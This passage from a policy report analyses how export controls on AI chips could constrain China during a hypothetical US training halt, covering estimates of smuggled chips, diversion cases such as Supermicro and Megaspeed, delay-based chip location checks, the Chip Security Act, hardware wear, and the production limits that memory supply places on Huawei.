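To detect smuggling, researchers look for chips that go missing from the legitimate supply chain and restricted chips that turn up for sale in China. They compare different chip models by converting them to H100 equivalents, dividing a chip's top 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an A100 as about 0.3.

CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. That implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* built on that figure to estimate the total through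 2025.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines an estimate of chips diverted from the supply chain with an estimate of sales inside China. For the first, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gave 700,000. The combined median is 660,000.

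The more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical capacity in SemiAnalysis's figure, mentioned earlier, would power 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If the chips were all B200s drawing about 2 kilowatts each, they would be the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of Chinese compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | – |
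| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 27% (14–52%) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 35% (19–57%) |
| SemiAnalysis, converted | To late 2026 | 1.1–1.7 million | None given | – |

The shares are based on China having another 1.2 million H100 equivalents that it bought legally or made itself, roughly the amount Epoch AI's figures imply. They exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. SemiAnalysis's figure covers most of another year, so it can be higher than Epoch AI's without contradicting it.

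Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because it doesn't know how much smuggling escapes notice. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders. That the two methods agree is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because both rely on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

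Customs records offer a partial check on estimates of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. Lawful trade can also produce such gaps. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they are going next, so a server lawfully sent through Hong Kong can appear in only one set of figures. Still, a gap this large on a single route makes Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 look more plausible than CNAS's lower bound of 13,000 for 2024.

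### How the chips get there

A Chinese buyer typically pays a broker, who uses or sets up a company in a country with lighter controls. That company orders servers and tells the manufacturer they are for its own data centre. After delivery, another intermediary re-exports them to China. The manufacturer may see only an ordinary customer in, for example, Singapore, and the final buyer may never deal with an American firm.

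The trade is fairly open inside China because selling these chips there is not a crime. *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors online in 2024. Chips worth $1 billion reached China in the three months after the United States tightened controls in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* investigation described in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Those chips included B200s, which no American company could lawfully sell there.

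The largest American case concerns the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accused several employees of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, from which brokers moved them to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, but they also allege that most of the servers went there and that the front company could not have stored or used what it was ordering. They had not yet proved this in court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

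In October 2025, Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling in a much smaller case. The plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s thought to have reached China. Those chips account for less than 1% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so admissions support only a small part of the total.

In its own investigation, Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to Quartz. Two entries in Epoch AI's list add up to the same amount and cover about 15,600 H100s. If these are the same servers, the Singapore case involved nearly nine times as many chips as the Hao Global plea.

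Manufacturers sometimes inspect installed servers, but a single visit soon after installation can confirm only that the servers were there that day. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the whole order as diverted.

### Megaspeed

US authorities have not charged Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company described earlier, or publicly found that it smuggled chips. The main public evidence against it is that Bloomberg reported it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the missing 50,000 seem to be Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so Epoch AI converts them to about 111,000 H100 equivalents. But the missing chips could be in storage,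 in transit or with a lawful buyer, and the low end of Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed is zero.

*Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

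BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had happened. The companies now need a licence for every item under the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). No charges or court filings were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

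The reason the listing took so long is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, recounts a *New York Times* report that Commerce stopped its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. The account relies largely on unnamed officials, and Commerce responded that it had acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement is consistent with a transfer between departments and doesn't settle whether anyone applied pressure.

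Nvidia emphasises that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without a formal order. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November, told two House committees that, to his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Huang had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, he now conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The committee's Republican majority, in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), says only that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. Neither version includes an admission about Megaspeed. Huang also could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company or what checks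 it had made.

A similar case during a halt would be a serious problem even if the government eventually won. Seventeen months is longer than the year Amodei hoped a slowdown could gain, and a developer could finish several training runs in that time.

### A small agency and a very large market

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024 for licensing and enforcement across all controlled goods. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, roughly 600 times as much, and the servers in the Supermicro case were worth 13 times the agency's annual budget. BIS had fewer than 600 employees, only some of whom worked on enforcement, and for years a single officer was responsible for checking exports across South-East Asia and Australia.

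The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because BIS doesn't have to watch every port. Nvidia and a handful of server makers handle most of the chips and could do much of the checking themselves. But these companies earn money from each sale, and a front company's plausible papers give them an excuse not to look further. BIS can also act on a suspicion without waiting for a trial. In the Supermicro case, it put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment.

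As evidence of strict enforcement, the Trump administration's Departments of Commerce and Justice cite the 17 defendants and claim an eighteenfold increase in penalties over the Biden administration. But the increase covers all export-control cases, and a few large settlements over other goods could account for much of it. A better measure would be the proportion of exported chips that BIS can locate a year later, but BIS doesn't publish that figure. ChinaTalk could only hope that the government had a credible secret estimate of China's compute.

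### Finding a chip with a stopwatch

A chip could help to establish its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. In optical fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly, the practical figure is nearer 100. If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 450 kilometres of the server. A reply from Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city, almost 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

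Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. The random number prevents a smuggler from preparing an answer in advance, and relaying the question to China and back only makes the reply slower.

A slow reply is harder to interpret. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a congested network. The method is good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, but much worse at proving that it isn't. Supporters generally claim that it can identify a chip's country or region, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China. It would be less reliable in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, unless a trusted server was nearby.

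A chip that doesn't respond could be broken, in a warehouse, behind a firewall or in a Chinese data centre. The government would need a rule for such cases, perhaps requiring the owner to show the chip to an inspector within a week. A smuggler could also try to extract a chip's secret key and install it in a cheap device in Johor, which would respond in place of the chip in Shenzhen. The system's security therefore depends heavily on how well the manufacturer protects the key.

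Location checks don't show who is using a chip or for what. If a Chinese developer rents a cluster in Johor, every chip correctly passes its location check. These checks can support remote access rules only by confirming where the hardware is.

Inspections can also detect some smuggling, with no new technology. If an operator had really lost 50,000 of 136,000 chips, an inspector who picked ten serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would find at least one missing about 99% of the time. If only 5% were missing, checking 60 serial numbers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The inspector has to choose the numbers and visit at short notice, or the operator could move chips between sites to pass the inspection.

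### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Act would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The Secretary could choose timed signals, on-site audits or company attestations, so the Act would not guarantee location checks.

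Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random, which gives an operator time to prepare. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. The Commerce Department could act before them, but a president who began a halt in early 2027 could not count on the system before the end of the year. Even then, chips exported before the requirement took effect might have no mechanism.

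The Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence authorisation bill in November. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had not previously supported the stricter limits on sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but on 3 December he agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but neither chamber had voted on the final text by 4 December.

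Nvidia's position is less clear than its trade association's. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalls Nvidia staff telling him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it. Its public objection has mostly been to "backdoors" and "kill switches", which it argues hackers could exploit. Checking a chip's location by measuring its reply time doesn't require the power to switch it off, though buyers may worry that a government that obtained location checks would soon ask for a kill switch.

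China has raised the same worry. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. If Chinese companies avoided American chips for this reason, legal sales would fall first. People who buy smuggled chips already accept considerable risk, and would probably keep the chips off the internet. The Chinese objection could matter more to a mutual halt, in which both governments might want a way to confirm where large clusters were.

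### What a halt would change

Smuggling would become more profitable if a halt came with a ban on all legal sales and rentals to Chinese companies, because those companies would bid more for smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which on a $400,000 server already leaves $200,000 to $400,000 to divide among the people who move it. Beijing might also give more help than it does now, for example by financing purchases through state companies or asking a friendly government to vouch for a false buyer. Such vouching would help a broker more than a higher price, since false papers from a real ministry are much harder for Nvidia to question.

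A halt would also put more chips on the market. American developers that could no longer train new models might sell some of theirs, and a sale inside the United States needs no export licence. The Hao Global case shows that a smuggling route can start with a small domestic company. A government planning a halt would therefore want to track exports and large domestic resales, at least those of whole clusters.

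Ending legal sales to China would make diverted chips easier to recognise. The United States currently lets some H200s into China case by case, so an inspector or informant who sees one there can't tell whether it is legal without its serial number. If those sales stopped, any newly made American chip in China would be evidence of smuggling, as would a request to Nvidia for repairs or software from a company that wasn't supposed to have its chips. Stricter licensing in Malaysia and Singapore would also leave fewer large shipments to check. But someone would still have to see the chip or the request, and American officials have little access to Chinese data centres.

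Even a large cut in smuggling would not prevent a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. If enforcement during a halt cut this by three-quarters, the remaining 120,000 could complete 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40% of peak speed. The chips in the Supermicro case alone could complete the same number in about three weeks.

But smugglers would have to deliver those chips to one developer, and many of the known orders are much smaller. One Chinese vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would take four years to reach 10^26 operations. According to Quartz, Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres, an average of about 3,200 each. If these performed like H100s, an average site would take about two and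 a half years to reach 10^26 operations.

For most Chinese developers, smuggled chips would supplement other supplies. These chips are well suited to experiments and to running finished models. But a government-backed developer with access to a smuggling channel like the one prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case might manage a frontier training run.

Stopping smuggling would delay Chinese developers less than the totals suggest. If smuggled chips are 35% of Chinese compute, removing all of them would leave 65%. By the rough square-root relation used earlier, developers would then work at about 81% of their present pace, and a three-month lag would grow to 3.7 months. Preventing smuggling would matter much more if the United States had already cut off legal sales and rentals, because smuggled chips would then be most of the new American compute China received. Even perfect enforcement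 from the first day of a halt would leave the chips that arrived in 2024 and 2025 running in Chinese data centres.

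## Chips already in foreign hands

Foreign developers would keep the chips they had installed before a halt, and even a perfect ban on sales would only stop them from adding more. How soon a ban would constrain them depends on how many chips they have and how quickly those chips wear out.

### How much there is, and where

By the end of 2025, the leading chip designers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of that computing power. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

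The 5% leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk counted all of these and arrived at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 14% of the world total:

| Origin | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100s and AMD equivalents, bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | – |
| A800s and H800s, bought before October 2023 | 155,000 | – |
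| H20s and AMD equivalents, bought since | 245,000 | – |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The three lawful categories together total 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents. This range is the narrowest relative to its size because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of these chips are downgraded models made for China. They include 1.5 million H20s, each counted as about 0.15 of an H100, a conversion that, like TPP, ignores the H20's fast memory.

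A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need for their work, and also got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though the second method involved a good deal of guesswork.

China's stock has grown quickly since. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and 8.8 million a year later, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2027 forecast assumes the trend from before the November 2026 rule continues. About 24% of the current total is rented abroad and 22% smuggled, according to a Korean news report on the IFP study by 정 (2026), *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. Excluding the chips rented abroad, about 3.5 million H100 equivalents are inside China.

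Chinese government statistics are similar. The country had over 2,450 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. Chinese statistics normally count 16-bit operations, so the July total is equivalent to roughly 2.5 million H100s, five months before the date of IFP's estimate.

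A developer could not use all of these chips for one model. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes a shortage of advanced chips, while weaker ones sit partly idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. The chips are also scattered across sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to calculate that the campus has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. A government that saw a US halt as its chance to overtake could reduce these problems by moving chips between sites and writing better software.

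ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use their rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from South-East Asia. This is unconvincing, because the chips in a training cluster exchange data mainly with each other, so the delay to Beijing hardly affects them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their best models on rented chips in South-East Asia.

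Estimates for the rest of the world are much rougher because Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the same share held for the 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year, about 5 million were abroad. Subtracting those in China leaves a little over 3 million for all other countries, a figure that could easily be wrong by a million. American cloud companies own many of these chips, so the US government could issue orders about them under US law.

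A developer in Paris can rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the 20 million chips sold from 2022 through 2025. For Mistral or Cohere, the chips that matter are those that cloud companies will still rent them after a halt begins.

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up before American export controls took effect. The press reported in the summer of 2024 that a restriction on high-bandwidth memory was coming, and Huawei and others stockpiled Samsung's memory before the rule arrived in December. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips, which use eight each.

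Huawei still relies partly on that purchase. According to Epoch AI, it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes, and the figure could be around 1% with Chinese-made memory alone. The stockpile, smuggling and substitutes together may therefore account for most of Huawei's current output.

Huawei obtained its stock of processor dies through deception. TSMC had been barred from making Huawei's chips since 2020, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The Canadian firm TechInsights found them in October 2024 when it took a 910B apart. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List three months later. By then US officials believed that TSMC had made more than two million of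 these dies, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Huawei's 910B contains one such die and its 910C contains two. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C, which would need 1.9 million dies. TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly all of them, although the Chinese manufacturer SMIC certainly made some. Much of Huawei's current production still uses the TSMC stockpile, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Huawei obtained roughly two years of supply through one front company.

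On 12 November 2026, a week before BIS published its rule on remote access, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies also hurrying to rent capacity because the House had already passed a bill against such rentals. Rented capacity is harder to hoard than dies and memory stacks, which keep for years in a warehouse, because an operator can be ordered to end the contract.

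A public debate in Congress over a halt would probably give buyers more warning than any of these rules did. On IFP's forecast, computing power inside China would grow by about 200,000 H100 equivalents a month during 2027 without any special effort. If a bill took three months to pass, China would add 600,000 in that time, more than all the chips it bought lawfully from foreign companies through 2025. Export controls could not have prevented all of this growth, since some of the chips would be Huawei's own. But buyers who expected a halt would try to buy faster than that, and they would have space for the chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China. Most of it holds ordinary servers, but at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the full capacity could support 17 million H100s.

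Developers in friendly countries, who need no licence, could stockpile even more easily, especially if American customers expected a halt and cancelled their orders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, and that the chips may start work weeks or months later. The number of chips in use abroad would therefore keep growing for a while after the last sale unless the government also stopped servers in transit.

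### How fast a fleet wears out

Chips break, and they also become obsolete. Operators publish little about how often they break, and ChinaTalk makes no deduction for burnt-out chips. The best public evidence is probably Meta's account of training Llama 3. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta blamed about 220 interruptions on faulty chips or their memory. As an annual rate, that is

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%.

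This probably overstates permanent losses, since restarting fixes many faults. But Meta's chips were new and well cooled, and Meta could return broken ones. Smuggled chips in an improvised data centre may not last as long.

Suppose that the 3.5 million H100 equivalents inside China received no replacements at all from January 2027. If a constant share fails each year, the usable fleet is

initial stock × (1 − annual loss)^years.

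The table applies this to three rates: an optimistic 3%, the 9% from Meta's run and a pessimistic 20%. The last row uses the 9% rate and assumes that nobody can replace a broken chip and that operators stop using any eight-chip server that loses one.

| Annual loss | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4 million (97%) | 3.3 million (94%) | 3.2 million (91%) |
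| 9% | 3.2 million (91%) | 2.9 million (83%) | 2.6 million (75%) |
| 20% | 2.8 million (80%) | 2.2 million (64%) | 1.8 million (51%) |
| 9%, without replacing chips | 1.6 million (47%) | 0.8 million (22%) | 0.4 million (10%) |

The last row is far too pessimistic for most of the fleet, because each H100 sits on its own module, which a technician can move to another server. An operator that began with 1,000 full servers and lost 9% of its chips would have 7,280 left, enough to fill 910 servers. Operators also keep spares. ServerNews reports that tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in one of Meta's superclusters sit idle until working ones fail. Newer systems are harder to repair this way because they put several processors on one board. The power supplies, fans and optical links around the chips also fail, but Chinese factories make all of these.

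So a US halt of a year or two could not rely on existing chips wearing out. Even if 20% wore out each year, more than three-fifths of them would still be running at the end of 2028, not counting any chips China made or smuggled in the meantime.

Export controls could keep older chips abroad in use for longer than past replacement cycles suggest. IFP found that developers used earlier generations of AI chips for frontier training for about four years, when they could buy replacements. At that rate, the H100s that arrived in 2023 would be retired in 2027. But developers mostly retire a chip because a newer one does the same work with less electricity, so a developer that can't buy the newer one has a strong reason to keep using the old one. If the American frontier stood still, developers using old chips would also have less to catch up with, and better algorithms would let them do more with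 those chips each year.

### Reaching an installed chip

*Repairs* are the most obvious thing to withhold. The EAR already forbid anyone to service a chip they know was exported illegally, and Nvidia would not service a smuggled cluster. BIS's May 2026 guidance allows Chinese-owned data centres abroad to maintain the chips they have. BIS could go further by withdrawing that permission and refusing licences for spare parts.

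Repair shops in China would reduce this effect. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, one of them up to 500 a month. If all twelve were that large, they could handle 72,000 chips a year, as many as would fail in a fleet of 800,000 at a 9% annual failure rate. The shops can replace a fan or a faulty component on a board, but probably not a dead memory stack sealed into the same package as the processor. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well engineers outside Nvidia can maintain large clusters. Losing repairs might move a fleet from the 3% row above towards the 9% row, where it would have about a tenth less computing power after two years.

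*Software* is a limited lever because Nvidia's chips don't need the company's permission to run. They depend on CUDA, the Nvidia software that turns a developer's program into instructions for the chip, but an installed copy keeps working without updates. A cluster cut off from updates would gradually accumulate unfixed bugs and security holes, and new tools might not support it. But anyone can download most of this software, so a Chinese operator could get updates through someone in another country, and BIS generally doesn't control software that is freely available. The best Chinese developers can also write some of it themselves, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3. Direct help from Nvidia's engineers is easier to cut off, and a cloud company building its first large cluster would miss it more than DeepSeek would.

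*Remote disabling* would reach furthest, but Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. The owner would have to install any update that added one, and an owner who expected the chips to be disabled would stay on the old version. Concealing a kill switch in an ordinary update would probably work only once, and it would be the kind of backdoor that Chinese regulators have accused Nvidia of hiding.

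New chips could have such a mechanism from the start. Researchers have proposed a design in which each chip holds a counter and runs only with a valid permit, a short file signed with a secret key. A permit might allow one chip to run for 90 days. When it expires, the chip slows down or stops until its owner loads a new one. A smuggler could not avoid this by keeping the chip offline, as he could if the shutdown depended on a signal from Washington.

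The permits have considerable drawbacks. A thief who obtained the signing key could keep any chip running, and a failure at the office that issued permits could shut down every chip that needed one, including those in hospitals. Foreign governments would be reluctant to rely on chips that another country could shut off, and some would pay more for Huawei chips instead. The permits would also come too late for China, since the chips already there do not require them and a strict halt would end new sales anyway. They would work better in friendly countries, where developers would still be buying chips. A French company, for example, could receive chips to serve its customers and lose its permits if inspectors found it training a frontier model.

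For now, Washington can reliably cut off foreign developers only from installed chips that they do not own. China rents 24% of its computing power abroad, and the operators there can close its accounts. Withholding repairs and software would affect most of China's other chips only slowly, and would not affect the Huawei chips at Horinger.

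## Chips made outside US reach

Huawei's chips are made partly with American equipment, so the US government considers them subject to its export law. In 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US controls. BIS can hardly enforce this inside China, so the United States can only limit how many such chips China makes, mainly by withholding memory and machinery. If a halt came with an end to imports, rentals and smuggling, China's stock of chips could grow only as fast as its own factories could make them.

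### What China needs to make an AI chip

An AI chip requires a design, fabrication, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and software. China does well in design and packaging. Huawei and Cambricon design their own processors, and firms such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The United States imposed restrictions on exports of chip-design software to China in 2025 but soon withdrew them.

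Fabrication is harder because SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine lines using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. It uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometre light, and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and may be slightly misaligned with the last. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

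SMIC also has to throw away many of the dies it makes. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one is

e^(−defects per unit area × die area),

so a large die is much more likely to fail. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, each of which measures 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's previous AI chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of the larger size, and the current Ascend 950 has two of the smaller. The change gives Huawei more than three times as many working dies per wafer, which is probably why it accepted a smaller chip.

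Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

### Why memory is the tightest constraint

CXMT, China's largest memory company and main HBM producer, is only beginning to make HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own brand without naming the supplier. Huawei has therefore designed its chips around the memory it can get. The 950PR uses a slower, more plentiful type, while the 950DT uses the scarcer HBM.

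Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 shows how much depends on each source of memory. The last column counts the 950 as half an H100 and the 910C as about 0.8:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
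| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, which would remove most of the second row. The fourth row is the least certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

Analysts disagree about whether memory is the main bottleneck. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that fabrication was the main near-term bottleneck. He cited plans by SMIC and others to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a *month* by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and forecast that SMIC would no longer hold Huawei back.

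The two sets of figures can't both be right, and the annual ones look far too low. At the yields above, ten million phone processors would take about 31,000 wafers, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, so Chan's numbers are probably monthly. The Ascend 950s in the table would need about 43,000 wafers before packaging losses, or roughly two months of production even at the lower figure of 20,000 a month. Fabrication capacity still matters because phones and other AI chips compete for the same production lines, but SMIC could apparently make many more processors than Huawei has memory for.

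Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months because of the HBM shortage, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon and smaller rivals raised their prices similarly.

### Conflicting estimates of output

For 2025, estimates of Huawei's output ranged from 200,000 Ascends to more than 700,000. Rhodium Group attributes the low figure to sources inside the US government and says the gap arose because only the higher estimates counted dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. For 2026, the count also depends on which memory the chips use. Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in all, but only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. The total is the better measure of how much computing power China gains in 2026. The smaller figure is a better guide to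 what Huawei could make under a long embargo, provided the 950PRs, which need no HBM, are added to it.

Nvidia's output is much larger on any of these counts. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times Huawei's total. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC, and Huawei sold only about half of them. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, aims to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company needs the same SMIC production lines and scarce memory as Huawei, so part of any increase would come at Huawei's expense.

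During a halt, the total computing power of Huawei's chips matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's, and 880,000 H100 equivalents is a large amount. A tenth of that could complete 10^26 operations in 33 days at 40% of peak speed.

### An Ascend and a Blackwell

The 950DT's closest current competitor is Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
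| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| TPP | 8,000 | 54,000 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 |
| Price | Above $37,000 | About $40,000 |

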